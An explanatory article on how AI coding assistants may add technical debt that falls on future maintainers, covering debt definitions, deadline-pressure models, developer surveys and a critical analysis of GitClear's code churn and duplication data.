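# Future maintainers and the technical debt left by AI coding assistants

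## Technical debt and the people who pay for it

In software engineering, technical debt means design or code choices that save time now but make later changes slower or riskier. It matters for AI coding assistants because one person instructs the assistant, but someone else often has to make those later changes.

Suppose a developer has to add payment by bank transfer to her company's web shop for a release tomorrow. The shop handles card payments through one routine that several parts of the shop share. She could ask an assistant to make that routine cover both methods, but this would mean changing working code and testing everything that depends on it, which would take about eight hours. Instead, she asks the assistant to copy the routine and change the copy, which takes two hours. The copy works, and customers can pay by bank transfer the next morning.

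The debt creates extra work at the next change. When a tax rule changes, someone has to find both routines, work out which differences between them the developer intended, and then edit and test both. A person who does not know about the copy will correct one routine and leave the other wrong. The extra work at each such change is the *interest* on the debt. The one-off work of removing the debt, here by merging the two routines, is the *repayment cost*. (Researchers usually call this "principal", but in writing about AI that word also means a person who gives instructions.) The developer in this story is the *requester*. Whoever later has to understand, fix or extend the code is the *future maintainer*. This may be the same developer in six months, a colleague, a stranger, or an AI agent, meaning an assistant that also edits files and runs commands by itself over many steps.

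### What counts as debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with borrowing in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a short account of building software for managers of short-term securities. He wrote that shipping first-time code is like going into debt. A little debt speeds development if the team promptly pays it back with a rewrite, but every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest. He accepted some debt, and compared working out a whole program in detail before writing any of it to insisting on payment in full and in advance. He worried about teams that never rewrite, because a large stock of immature code makes a program impossible to master and can bring an entire engineering organisation to a standstill.

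Every member of Cunningham's small team had at least a general knowledge of the whole program, about four megabytes of source code. The people who took on the debt were more or less the same people who repaid it, so the comparison worked without anyone asking who owed whom.

A research definition came much later, at a 2016 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Researchers, practitioners and tool vendors there agreed on a wording that Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues (2016) published in *Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering*. It defines technical debt as design or implementation constructs that are "expedient in the short term" but "can make future changes more costly or impossible". The debt is an actual or contingent liability (contingent because the extra work may never be needed), and it affects only internal qualities of the system, mainly maintainability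 and evolvability. Maintainability is how easily someone who may not have written the code can understand, correct and change it, and evolvability is how easily the system can be built on further. A checkout page that charges customers twice is therefore a defect, and the work of fixing it counts as interest on technical debt only if an earlier shortcut caused it.

The seminar distinguished between recurring and accruing interest. Recurring interest is the slower changes, extra faults and lost quality in ordinary work. Accruing interest is the extra work of building new software that depends on the flawed part. In the payment example, editing two routines for every tax change is recurring interest. If a colleague then builds a refund feature on top of the copy, the added difficulty is accruing interest, and merging the two routines later also becomes harder.

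A second Dagstuhl workshop, in November 2024, kept the definition unchanged. In its manifesto, *Reframing Technical Debt*, Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues (2025) add that interest accumulates until someone resolves the debt or it becomes irrelevant, for instance because nobody touches the code any more. They also warn against calling every flaw a debt, since ugly code qualifies only if it makes the software harder to change. A count of suspicious patterns is therefore not a measure of debt. Such tools can also miss debt, as the 2016 participants reported that the most significant debt in industrial cases came from design trade-offs that code-quality measures do not detect. Industry often uses the word more loosely. Bill Curtis of CAST, which sells software analysis, told the 2016 seminar that most managers mean any flaw they will have to pay to correct, whatever its origin.

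The later manifesto states that teams must manage debt in AI-generated code like any other debt, and it labels this as a belief of its signatories.

### Deliberate or inadvertent, prudent or reckless

People also disagree about whether plain bad work counts as technical debt. The programmer Robert C. Martin argued that a mess is not a debt, and that the term should cover only considered decisions to release early and accept trouble later. In *Technical Debt Quadrant*, the software designer Martin Fowler (2009) replied that debt is a metaphor, so what matters is whether it helps people think and talk about design problems, and he thought it helped with messes too. He proposed classifying debt instead as deliberate or inadvertent, depending on whether the team knows it is taking on debt, and as prudent or reckless, depending on whether doing so makes sense.

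*Managing Technical Debt* (Allman, 2012) reports the phrases Fowler attached to the combinations. "We must ship now and deal with consequences" is prudent and deliberate. "We don't have time for design" is deliberate but reckless, and Fowler's reason is that people underestimate how soon poor design starts to slow them down. "What's layering?" is reckless and inadvertent, the debt of a team that does not know good practice. (Layering is a standard way of separating the parts of a program.) "Now we know how we should have done it" is prudent and inadvertent, and Fowler held that even excellent teams cannot avoid this kind of debt, because it can take a year of work on a project to understand what the design should have been.

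The copied payment code is a deliberate debt because the developer explicitly asked for a copy. Whether it is prudent depends on things the code does not show, such as whether she has scheduled time next week to merge the two routines. If she had asked only for working bank transfers by tomorrow, and had not closely read the assistant's code, which nearly duplicated the card routine, the same code would be an inadvertent debt on her side. She could not schedule time for merging the routines if she did not know about the duplication.

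### A claim without a voice

Unlike Cunningham's small team, most organisations have to consider who will deal with their technical debt. Allman writes that the person who takes on the debt can usually leave it to others, and he considers this perhaps the most pernicious difference between technical and financial debt. Many developers never maintain their own code. Many companies hand finished software from their best programmers to a lower-paid maintenance group, and the original author may have left for another project or employer before the debt falls due. Allman also counts help-desk staff, the operations people who keep systems running, and customers among those who bear the burden. His article draws on his experience as an engineer rather than a survey, so it gives reasons to expect this pattern but doesn't show how common it is.

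R. Edward Freeman's 1984 book *Strategic Management*, which made the term *stakeholder* standard, defines it as any group or individual who can affect the achievement of an organisation's objectives or is affected by it. Future maintainers fit this definition, but so does nearly everyone else around a company, so later writers asked which stakeholders managers actually attend to. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) argues that stakeholders get more attention the more of three attributes a manager sees in them: power, legitimacy and urgency. Power is the ability to make the organisation do what it otherwise would not. A claim is legitimate if people accept it as proper, and urgent if it cannot wait.

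The requester has all three on the evening before the release. She gives the assistant its instructions, she is doing the job her employer pays her for, and the deadline is tomorrow. The future maintainer's claim is just as legitimate, since he will work on the same product for the same employer, and the company depends on his being able to do it. But he is not in the conversation, and if the company has not hired him yet, nobody can mention him by name. His claim is also not urgent yet, because the first tax change may be months away. When that change arrives with a legal deadline, his claim will be urgent, but the copy will have been in use for a long time and he will be too late to influence the decision.

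Future maintainers have little power over the code they inherit, mainly because they are absent when it is written. Some teams involve them earlier, and a maintainer who already works on the product and can reject a change at review does have power. Maintainers have the least power when code passes to a new team. Whether an assistant should itself act on behalf of absent maintainers is a separate, ethical question.

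### When a shortcut pays, and for whom

The size of the transfer depends on how often somebody has to work with the affected code. Fowler (2019) stresses in *Technical Debt* that interest on technical debt, unlike bank interest, does not build up with time alone, so even dreadful code adds no work if nobody needs to modify it. In his example, a feature that would take four days in a clean program takes six in a confusing one, so the interest is two days. Cleaning up would take five days. For a single feature, cleaning up first would take nine days in total, compared with six for carrying on. For three such features, cleaning up first would take seventeen days, compared with eighteen.

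This is enough for a simple rule. Let a shortcut save *s* hours now. Let *p* be the probability that the code survives long enough for people to keep changing it, *n* the number of later changes if it does, and *d* the extra hours each change costs because of the shortcut. The expected interest is then *p* × *n* × *d*, and the shortcut pays overall if

*s* > *pnd*.

The requester sees a different sum. If she makes only a share *q* of the later changes, her part of the interest is *q* times the total, and the shortcut pays her if

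*s* > *qpnd*.

The two tests give the same result only when the requester will do all the later work herself (*q* = 1). If her share is any smaller, some shortcuts are good for her but bad for the group.

The following numbers for the payment copy are invented but plausible. The copy saves six hours (*s* = 6). There is a one-in-five chance that the company soon drops bank transfers, so the probability that the code survives is *p* = 0.8. If it survives, it will need twenty changes (*n* = 20), each taking an extra three-quarters of an hour (*d* = 0.75), and the requester will make a quarter of them (*q* = 0.25). The expected interest is 0.8 × 20 × 0.75 = 12 hours.

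| | Hours saved now | Expected extra hours later | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | 6 | 3 | 3 gained |
| Everyone else | 0 | 9 | 9 lost |
| All together | 6 | 12 | 6 lost |

The requester saves three hours overall, while her colleagues and successors lose nine. With the other numbers fixed, the copy saves the group time only if there are fewer than ten later changes, but it saves her time if there are fewer than forty. She can choose it without ill will, and she may not have thought about the nine hours the others lose.

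Fowler thinks the rule's inputs are poor, because teams can only roughly estimate how long a feature would take in cleaner code. He also doubts *s* itself. He thinks bad internal quality slows a team within weeks, so a shortcut meant to speed up a release several weeks away may delay it. This objection hardly applies to a release due tomorrow. As for *d*, researchers are still testing whether code from AI agents carries more debt than human code. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) have registered a plan to give agents software issues that humans resolved before 2021, let them start from the same code, and compare the two sets of fixes with automatic inspection tools. They expect the agents to do worse, but have no results yet.

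The rule also assumes that nobody ever repays the debt. Suppose the team merges the two routines the week after the release, before any other change, and that this takes seven hours, one more than doing it properly would have added beforehand. The six-hour loss shrinks to one hour, which is a small loss for shipping on time and close to what Cunningham had in mind. Delay increases the loss. After four changes the team has already spent three hours on interest, and the merger itself may have grown, since more code now depends on the copy. At some point repayment stops making sense. Allman's test is whether the interest still to come exceeds the work of repayment. At three-quarters of an hour per change, nine remaining changes would not justify a seven-hour merger, though ten would. Even if the debt is repaid promptly, a colleague who does the merger loses seven hours while the requester keeps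 the six hours saved.

Discounting, which counts a future cost as smaller than the same cost today, does less to justify the shortcut than one might expect. If all twelve hours of interest fell two years from now, the team would have to discount them by about 41 per cent a year to bring them down to six. Real options analysis, a related tool, puts a value on waiting until more is known. If the shop may add a third payment method next quarter, a general routine designed tonight could turn out not to suit it, and the copy lets the team wait until it knows more. In the 2025 manifesto, Avgeriou and colleagues list both as standard ways of assessing value and note that product managers rarely apply them to technical debt.

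A single debt can also turn out much worse than the average. Allman describes how the chief information officer of the University of California, Berkeley, chose not to spend a million dollars upgrading an email system that the university planned to replace within twelve months. In November 2011 one disk failed, then another soon after, and the system went down during a period of unusually heavy use. If it had lasted the year, the university would probably have saved the million dollars. Debts can also compound, because each shortcut makes the next change harder. This means *d* may rise with every shortcut the team adds, although the rule treats it as constant.

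The rule's largest omission is the deadline. It counts only hours of work, and meeting a release date can be worth far more than the hours saved or lost. The 2025 manifesto lists contractual dates, early market entry and early user feedback among the reasons for taking on debt, and adds that debt can be the only way for a team short of both time and money to release at all. If meeting tomorrow's date is worth more to the company than six hours of its developers' time, the payment copy is the right choice overall. The company gets the benefit of meeting the deadline, but the copy's future maintainers still lose the nine hours.

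## How deadline pressure produces shortcuts, and what AI changes

The developer in the payment example could have told her manager that a clean bank-transfer feature needed another day. But everyone notices a late release, and only someone who reads the code can tell a copied routine from a shared one. Robert Austin of Harvard Business School starts from this difference in his widely discussed model of deadlines and software quality, published in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). It is an agency model, in which one person relies on another but cannot fully observe what the other does.

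*Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS, describes one of his cases. Developers at a manufacturing company were running late on software for a new plant. They took a shortcut they knew would eventually crash the system, but only after their own part in it had become less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, as they had expected, and the unplanned shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

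### Why a developer hides a delay

*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) sets out a model and then tests it. Two developers report to the same manager, and each has a task with a deadline. Each deadline has a probability *u* of being impossible to meet with good work. A developer knows whether her own deadline is impossible but knows nothing about her colleague's. If her deadline is possible, she does good work and finishes on time. If it is impossible, she either reports a delay or takes a shortcut that the manager cannot detect.

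Both choices can hurt her. If she reports a delay while her colleague appears to be on schedule, she looks bad, and her career suffers a penalty *C*. If he reports a delay too, neither looks worse than the other and there is no career penalty. A shortcut carries a smaller penalty *Q*, because bad software harms the company's reputation and, with it, everyone who develops software there. (If both take shortcuts, the penalty is larger than *Q* but still smaller than *C*.)

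Suppose she expects her colleague to be honest about delays. He will then finish on time with probability 1 − *u*, so her expected penalty for reporting a delay is (1 − *u*)*C*. A shortcut costs her *Q*. Reporting is the better choice when

(1 − *u*)*C* < *Q*, or equivalently *u* > 1 − *Q*/*C*.

Basten and colleagues set *C* at 4 points and *Q* at 2 in their experiments, which puts the threshold at the point where half of deadlines are impossible. If 40 per cent are impossible, someone who reports a delay loses 2.4 points on average, and someone who takes a shortcut loses 2, so the shortcut is the better choice. At 60 per cent, reporting loses only 1.6 points and becomes the better choice. Below the threshold, the model predicts a shortcut at every impossible deadline, so a tighter schedule produces more shortcuts. Above it, the model predicts no shortcuts, because so many people are late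 that lateness carries little stigma.

Austin concluded that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting deadlines more aggressively. The usual remedy is to add slack to each estimate, which makes impossible deadlines rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The few developers who still fall behind stand out more and have more reason to hide the delay. His rule of thumb, as reported by INFORMS, is to keep two sets of dates. Managers should plan with estimates that include slack, but give developers deadlines shorter than the best estimate, as stretch goals that few people regularly meet.

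The result depends on trust between the two developers. If one hides his delays, he always appears to be on schedule, so the other takes the full career penalty for reporting a delay. When nine in ten deadlines are impossible, a developer who reports a delay loses 0.4 points on average if his colleague is honest and 5.8 if his colleague takes shortcuts. In the second case, he would lose only 2.9 by taking a shortcut himself, so two developers who both take shortcuts have no reason to stop, however tight the deadlines are.

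Basten and colleagues ran what they describe as the first empirical tests of the model, with students close to finishing a software course at a German university. In the first experiment, 48 students made abstract choices for small payments over 48 rounds. In the second, 124 students did 11 rounds of simple web-page programming. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

| Experiment | Probability that a deadline is impossible | Shortcuts per 100 impossible deadlines | Shortcuts per 100 tasks |
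|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract choices | 0.4 | 75 | 30 |
| | 0.6 | 42 | 25 |
| | 0.75 | 44 | 33 |
| | 0.9 | 21 | 19 |
| Programming tasks | 0.4 | 58 | 26 |
| | 0.5 | 45 | 24 |
| | 0.7 | 37 | 27 |
| | 0.9 | 40 | 36 |

The researchers read the third column as support for Austin, since students who faced an impossible deadline were more willing to report it when such deadlines were common. But the model predicts that shortcuts will vanish above the threshold of one half, and they did not. The last column matters more to future maintainers. In the programming experiment, the tightest schedule produced the most shortcuts, 36 per hundred tasks compared with 26 under the loosest, because many more of its deadlines were impossible. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the main test counted every decision as a separate observation, although each student made many. When the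 researchers compared pairs of students instead, the programming experiment showed no significant trend.

Basten and colleagues themselves doubt that a company could work if nine in ten of its deadlines were impossible to meet. They suggest changing the penalties instead, for example by rewarding good software more than punctuality. They also expect the model to fit agile teams less well, because members of those teams talk to each other constantly.

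The model includes no future maintainer. A developer in it cares about quality because poor software reflects on her and her colleagues. If she expects to have changed employers before the problems appear, *Q* is smaller for her and the threshold rises. With *Q* at half a point instead of two, honesty would be her better choice only if more than 87 per cent of deadlines were impossible.

### How developers value later costs

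In Austin's game the penalties are fixed, and their timing makes no difference. Maintenance costs may be months or years away, and people tend to discount them even without doing any calculation. Psychologists call this temporal discounting. In *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*, Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues (2019) looked for it among 33 developers at two companies, using an online questionnaire that asked them to choose between building a feature and making a longer-term investment in the software's architecture. They told participants how uncertain the later outcomes were, because people who have to guess will treat a vague future as less likely and discount it further. They found that discounting was widespread but varied notably between individuals.

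Researchers measure discounting by finding the point at which someone has no preference between a smaller gain now and a larger one later. If *P* now is worth the same to a person as *F* after *t* years, the yearly discount rate is

ln(*F*/*P*) / *t*.

Becker and colleagues illustrate the formula with a 1981 experiment by the economist Richard Thaler. He asked students how much they would want later in place of a $15 lottery prize now. The median answers were $30 after three months, $60 after a year and $100 after three years, which correspond to yearly discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent. The rate drops as the delay grows, so a single fixed rate does not describe these students well.

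By the same formula, a rate of about 35 per cent a year is enough to shrink the payment copy's twelve hours of interest, all two years away, to the six hours it saved. (The 41 per cent given earlier is the same rate compounded once a year.) Even the lowest rate among Thaler's students is well above that, so a developer as impatient as they were would think the copy worthwhile even if she had to make every later change herself. However, lottery money is a poor stand-in for maintenance work, and the measured rates depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Becker and colleagues cite a review in which most results lay between 0 and 500 per cent a year.

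In *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with software practitioners and students. Both groups again discounted the future, but people with broader professional experience did so less than people with narrower experience. Fagerholm and colleagues suggest bringing a wider range of experience into decisions with long-term effects. That would address only the part of the problem caused by discounting, because a developer who does not discount the future at all can still ignore nine hours of work that will fall on her colleagues.

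### Cheaper shortcuts and more code

An AI assistant reduces the time needed for both the shortcut and the careful version of a feature. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a team without AI needs ten hours to build a small feature carefully and four hours to build it with a shortcut. With AI, it needs three hours and one hour, so the shortcut saves two hours instead of six. Suppose also that each shortcut still creates five hours of expected interest, or extra work later. Judged only by total time, the shortcut used to save one hour and now loses three, so a well-informed team would take fewer shortcuts.

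Suppose a team still works 70 hours after adopting AI, but produces three times as many features in that time. It took shortcuts in half its features before, and now takes them in only a third.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Features built in 70 hours | 10 | 30 |
| Careful versions | 5 | 20 |
| Shortcuts | 5 | 10 |
| Hours that the shortcuts save | 30 | 20 |
| Expected interest, in hours | 25 | 50 |

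Total interest doubles from 25 to 50 hours, although the team has become more careful. To keep it at 25 hours while output triples, the team would have to cut the share of shortcuts from a half to a sixth. The shortcuts also turn from a small gain for the team (30 hours saved, 25 lost) into a clear loss (20 saved, 50 lost).

The share may not fall that far. A requester who will make a quarter of the later changes bears only an hour and a quarter of the interest on each shortcut, which is less than the two hours she saves, so she still saves time by taking it. Deadlines may also get shorter. Austin's threshold doesn't depend on the number of hours saved, because his developers consider only whether good work fits within the deadline. If a manager learns that features now take an hour and allows two, the three-hour version is always late, and the developer is in the same position as someone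 who once had five hours for a ten-hour job. Developers also can't avoid shortcuts they don't know about, and they may not know about the ones the assistant wrote.

The most questionable assumption is that interest stays at five hours per shortcut. It would fall if AI also made later changes easier. In this example, total interest drops below its old level once the interest on each shortcut is under two and a half hours, and shortcuts save the team time overall again once it is under two. AI may also make the debt quicker to repay, since an assistant that can write a near-copy in minutes may be able to merge two copies quickly. Whether total debt rises therefore depends on whether AI cuts the work of understanding and changing old code as much as it cuts the work of writing new code.

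### What practitioners report

Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*. Six of the seven authors work at Penta Global Limited in Dhaka and the seventh at an American university. Every respondent used AI tools for development, and 93 per cent did so several times a day.

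Some of them described the effect of deadlines. One had pushed AI-generated code into a project without review because of a deadline. Another recalled a rushed project in which the developers gave the assistant too little documentation and let it make implementation decisions. The resulting code had needless checks, unnecessary functions and repetitive calls between parts of the software. A third had generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing, had still not looked at every file.

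The assistant in that last account produced some 13,000 lines a day, but a person still had to read them. A calculation like the one above can easily leave out that reading time. If the three hours for the careful version include reading the code properly, then skipping the reading is also a shortcut, and a tempting one when code arrives this fast.

When respondents chose from a list of management problems they had seen with AI-assisted development, 49 per cent picked unrealistic productivity expectations and 47 per cent picked poorer code review. On similar lists for design and code, half reported temporary workarounds and 43 per cent reported duplicated code. One respondent had inherited a six-stage approval system from an early version that AI wrote, and had to edit six places to change one value.

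About 90 per cent of these developers said that they always or often verify AI-generated code before using it, mostly by reading it, while 46 per cent run automated tests. But developers can check that code works without knowing why it was written that way. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees reported difficulty in recovering the reasons behind AI-generated code, which a future maintainer will have to work out again.

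Respondents also used AI to reduce debt. Of the 118 who gave a usable example of AI reducing debt, 46 described refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does. Of the 109 who gave a usable example of AI causing debt or other problems, 33 described rework. The survey asked everyone for both kinds of example, so these counts cannot show which effect is larger.

Jahan and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and professional networks, which probably attracted people with strong opinions about the tools or long experience with them. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may blame AI for problems that came from time pressure, unclear requirements or the state of the existing code. The study shows how deadlines and AI can combine to produce debt, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show how much AI adds.

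Some developers go further and practise vibe coding, in which they describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and let an assistant create and rewrite whole programs, often without inspecting the code closely. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe their own experience of it, including work on a prototype platform for analysing and refactoring code. In the first stage, they had a dashboard and other working parts within minutes, which they thought would otherwise have taken weeks.

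Then the analysis results did not display correctly. Each time they asked the assistant for a fix, it made large changes, such as rewriting how the program kept track of its data or adding error handlers and debugging panels. The program grew by hundreds of lines at a time, but the fault remained. Eventually they read the code themselves and found a simple mismatch between the part that served the data and the part that displayed it, which the extra modules and overlapping logic had made harder to find.

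The team was trying out a new way of working on an early prototype, so a customer's deadline is an unlikely explanation. They seem to have kept making requests because that took so much less effort than reading the code. A prototype like this does no lasting harm if the team throws it away. Waseem and colleagues recommend vibe coding for internal tools, early ideas and proofs of concept, and see the danger in building production systems the same way. Their article is an experience report, and its chart of debt rising over a project is an illustration not based on data.

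### Pressure to use AI and to produce more

Employers influence how much code developers ask an assistant to write. Atlassian, which sells software tools to development teams, surveyed 1,155 developers and 405 technical leaders for its 2026 report on developer experience. According to IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*, 60 per cent of the developers said their organisation treats AI use as a sign of productivity, and 41 per cent said they sometimes use AI more than necessary because they feel others expect it. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis* that 64 per cent of the leaders associated greater use of AI with better outcomes.

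In the survey, 87 per cent of developers said AI helps them deliver work faster. But the share who said it saves them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 per cent in 2025 to about a quarter in 2026. (ITPro's *Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes* gives 25 per cent and IT Masters Mag 26.) If managers set this year's deadlines by last year's savings, more of those deadlines will be impossible to meet with good work, which is the pressure that Austin's *u* stands for. The survey did not test this, and the fall is uncertain because the sample changed. The 2025 edition covered 3,500 people in six countries, more than twice the number surveyed in 2026.

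Atlassian warns that its data are self-reported and that the correlations do not prove causation. The company also has a commercial interest in finding that organisations need a clearer AI strategy. The 41 per cent figure is about overusing AI, which a developer can do while still writing clean code.

Such pressure matters more if managers cannot see the debt it produces. ITPro's *AI might help speed up software development* reports a 2026 survey by Harness, another seller of software development tools, in which 94 per cent of respondents said that measures of engineering performance leave out factors such as technical debt and burnout. Austin assumed in 2001 that a manager sees the finish date but not the shortcut. A manager who also tracks AI use or the amount of code produced can observe more than Austin's manager could and still miss the shortcut.

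### Whether an agent responds to a deadline

All this evidence concerns people, so it does not establish whether telling an AI agent about a deadline makes its code less maintainable. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same task and starting code twice, mentioning a deadline in only one request. They could then compare the results using static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it, and by measuring how long other developers or agents take to make a later change to each version.

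Austin's model doesn't directly predict how an agent will respond to a deadline, because an agent has no promotion to lose by reporting a delay. If a deadline does affect the agent's code, it is more likely to do so through the wording of the request. An agent may read "I need this by tomorrow" as a request for the smallest change that works. It could just as well read it as a fact about the schedule, and by the invented figures above, a careful three-hour version would still be ready in time.

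## Code churn, duplication and refactoring in the GitClear data

GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work, has classified hundreds of millions of changed lines in repositories, the shared stores for programs' code. Each time a developer saves a set of changes (a *commit*), the repository records which lines changed, when, and under whose name. This record is more exact than developers' own accounts of AI and technical debt, which depend on what they notice and remember. GitClear's reports are a common source for the claim that AI makes code harder to maintain.

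### How GitClear classifies a changed line

*Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) sets out GitClear's categories. William Harding is the company's chief executive and Matthew Kloster is its chief technology officer.

| Category | What GitClear counts |
|---|---|
| Added | A new line that is not a small edit of an existing one |
| Deleted | A line that someone removes and does not put back for at least two weeks |
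| Updated | An existing line in which about three words or fewer change |
| Moved | A line cut from one place and pasted unchanged into another file or function |
| Copied | The same line committed to several files or functions in a single commit |
| Find-and-replaced | The same text swapped for other text in three or more places |

They leave out trivial changes, such as those to spacing, and files that other programs generate automatically.

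A line counts as code churn if a developer adds it to the shared repository and someone then reverts or substantially revises it within two weeks. Churn is not one of the shares that add up to 100 per cent, because an added line can also count as churn.

Under these rules, the payment copy would count mostly as added code. GitClear would have counted the shared lines as copied only if the developer had committed both routines together, but the original had been in the repository for a long time. Harding and Kloster acknowledge this problem, and suspect that the true amount of copying may be about double what they measure. GitClear would record churn if the team merged the routines a week later, because merging rewrites or deletes week-old lines, but would record none if nobody ever merged them.

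GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of refactoring, because developers often move code when they turn it into a routine that several parts of a program can share. This measure can miss refactoring by AI, because GitClear counts a line as moved only if it is unchanged apart from its indentation. If an agent restructures a file by rewriting it with small differences, GitClear will probably count deleted and added lines instead.

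### Three reports, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 report covers 153 million changed lines of code from January 2020 to December 2023. About two-thirds of the data came from companies that agreed to share it anonymously, and the rest from open-source projects.

| Share of changed lines (per cent) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 39.2 | 39.5 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| Moved | 25.0 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 16.9 |
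| Copied | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| Churned | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

Harding and Kloster linked these trends to the spread of GitHub Copilot, reporting a correlation of 0.98 between churn and the share of developers using it. But the calculation uses only four yearly values, and the shares of users are rough estimates: none in 2020 and 2021, 10 per cent in 2022 and 30 per cent in 2023. Almost anything that grew over those years would correlate with them, as the number of repositories in GitClear's own sample does, at 0.95. The timing also fits poorly with the AI explanation. The share of moved code had its largest yearly drop in 2022, when by these estimates at most one developer in ten used Copilot and ChatGPT was not released until November.

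The report's best-known claim was a forecast that churn would reach 7.1 per cent in 2024, double its 2021 level. Harding and Kloster obtained it by asking an OpenAI model to fit a quadratic curve to the values for 2022 and 2023. Such a curve needs at least three points, so two years of data could not determine it.

GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024. According to a blog post by Maric (2026), the copied share rose from 8.3 per cent in 2021 to 12.3 per cent in 2024. The moved share fell by 44 per cent in one year to below 10 per cent, according to Bowley's *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact on code quality*, and copied lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time.

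This report also counted duplicate blocks, meaning five or more lines that repeat adjacent code. Blocks are more informative for a maintainer than single lines because they are more likely to contain logic that someone will have to correct in several places. *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025), published by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, reported an eightfold increase in such blocks during 2024. GitClear itself advertised "4x more code cloning".

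In October 2025 GitClear presented newer figures in a set of slides, LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025). Between 2022 and 2025 the share of moved lines fell from 20.6 to 6.9 per cent, the share of copied lines rose from 9.6 to 16.9 per cent, and churn rose from 3.3 to 5.1 per cent. The first report had put churn in 2022 at 4.0 per cent, so the two series cannot be joined. Even so, churn in 2025 was well below the 7.1 per cent forecast for 2024.

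The 2026 report, produced with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of all commits. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives these results:

| Measure | Change | Possible consequence for a maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication (five or more consecutive meaningful lines repeated) | up 81% | More copies to find and correct |
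| Moved code | down 70% | Fewer shared routines to change in one place |
| Changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year | down 74% | Old code that fewer people understand |
| Error masking | up 47% | Faults that appear late and far from their cause |
| Calls to other functions in new commits | down 35% | More functions that repeat what existing ones do |

Error masking is code that lets a program continue after something unexpected happens, without dealing with the cause. Suppose the bank's reply to a transfer arrives without a reference number. Ordinary code might stop with an error, and a developer could find the cause quickly. Code that masks the error stores a blank and continues, and the fault may be discovered only weeks later, when the accounts do not match. Harding told LeadDev that maintainers then have to work out which error handling has a real purpose and which the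 AI added because it was expedient. GitClear measures the density of constructs such as blocks that catch errors. Careful programmers use these too, and a payment system that keeps running after one faulty reply may be well designed.

The fall in changes to old code is also ambiguous. It may be harmless because, as Fowler pointed out, technical debt creates no extra work in code that runs correctly and that nobody needs to change. The fall is bad for maintainers if developers are building new features beside old ones that they should have extended.

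LeadDev says the comparisons are with pre-AI levels, but the data begin in 2023, when Harding and Kloster thought 30 per cent of developers already used Copilot. The duplication figures are also hard to reconcile. Duplicate blocks can't have multiplied by eight during 2024 and be only 81 per cent above their earlier level in 2026 unless they became much rarer in between, but Harding described a rise that had slowed. GitClear has probably changed either what it counts or what it divides the count by.

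GitClear has a commercial interest in these findings. Harding and Kloster recommend developer analytics tools, including their own, to detect the problems they describe. The company gave out the 2025 report in exchange for business contact details. In a public note, GitClear (2025) listed "possible ways to frame" the results, including "The year that copy/paste won". However, the 2024 report includes the yearly counts behind its percentages, so outsiders can check some of its conclusions.

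### Falling shares and growing totals

The share of moved code can fall even if a team refactors as much as before. Suppose a team changes 1,000 lines in a month, and 250 of them, or 25 per cent, are moved lines. After adopting AI, the team still moves 250 lines a month, but its other changes double from 750 to 1,500. The moved share is now 250 out of 1,750, or about 14 per cent.

AI tools do seem to increase the total number of commits. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched users of AI tools with similar developers. They estimate that tools that complete code as a developer types raise the number of commits by 40 per cent. The cumulative increase is 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents.

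The counts in the 2024 report show how much this matters. Dividing them by the number of people who committed code each year gives the following:

| Lines per committer | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changed lines | 1,815 | 2,084 | 2,228 | 2,463 |
| Moved | 453 | 515 | 456 | 417 |
| Copied | 150 | 176 | 210 | 258 |
| Churned | 60 | 76 | 88 | 136 |

The share of changed lines that were moved fell by about a third between 2020 and 2023, but the average committer moved only 8 per cent fewer lines. Most of the fall in the share came from growth in other kinds of change. Moved lines per committer fell by 19 per cent when measured from their peak in 2021. These averages may not be comparable across years, because the number of repositories grew from 497 to 1,294 and the newer ones may differ from the older ones.

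Copying and churn rose by more than growth in the total number of changed lines can explain. Between 2020 and 2023, the number of lines changed per committer rose by 36 per cent, while the number copied rose by 72 per cent and the number churned more than doubled. Both therefore made up a larger share of the total.

Changes to old code follow the same pattern as moved lines. Harding and Kloster recorded how old each line was when someone revised or deleted it. Between 2022 and 2023, lines one to two years old fell from 4.4 to 3.0 per cent of these changes, although their number rose from 77,463 to 82,405. Their share fell because revisions to code less than two weeks old rose by 71 per cent.

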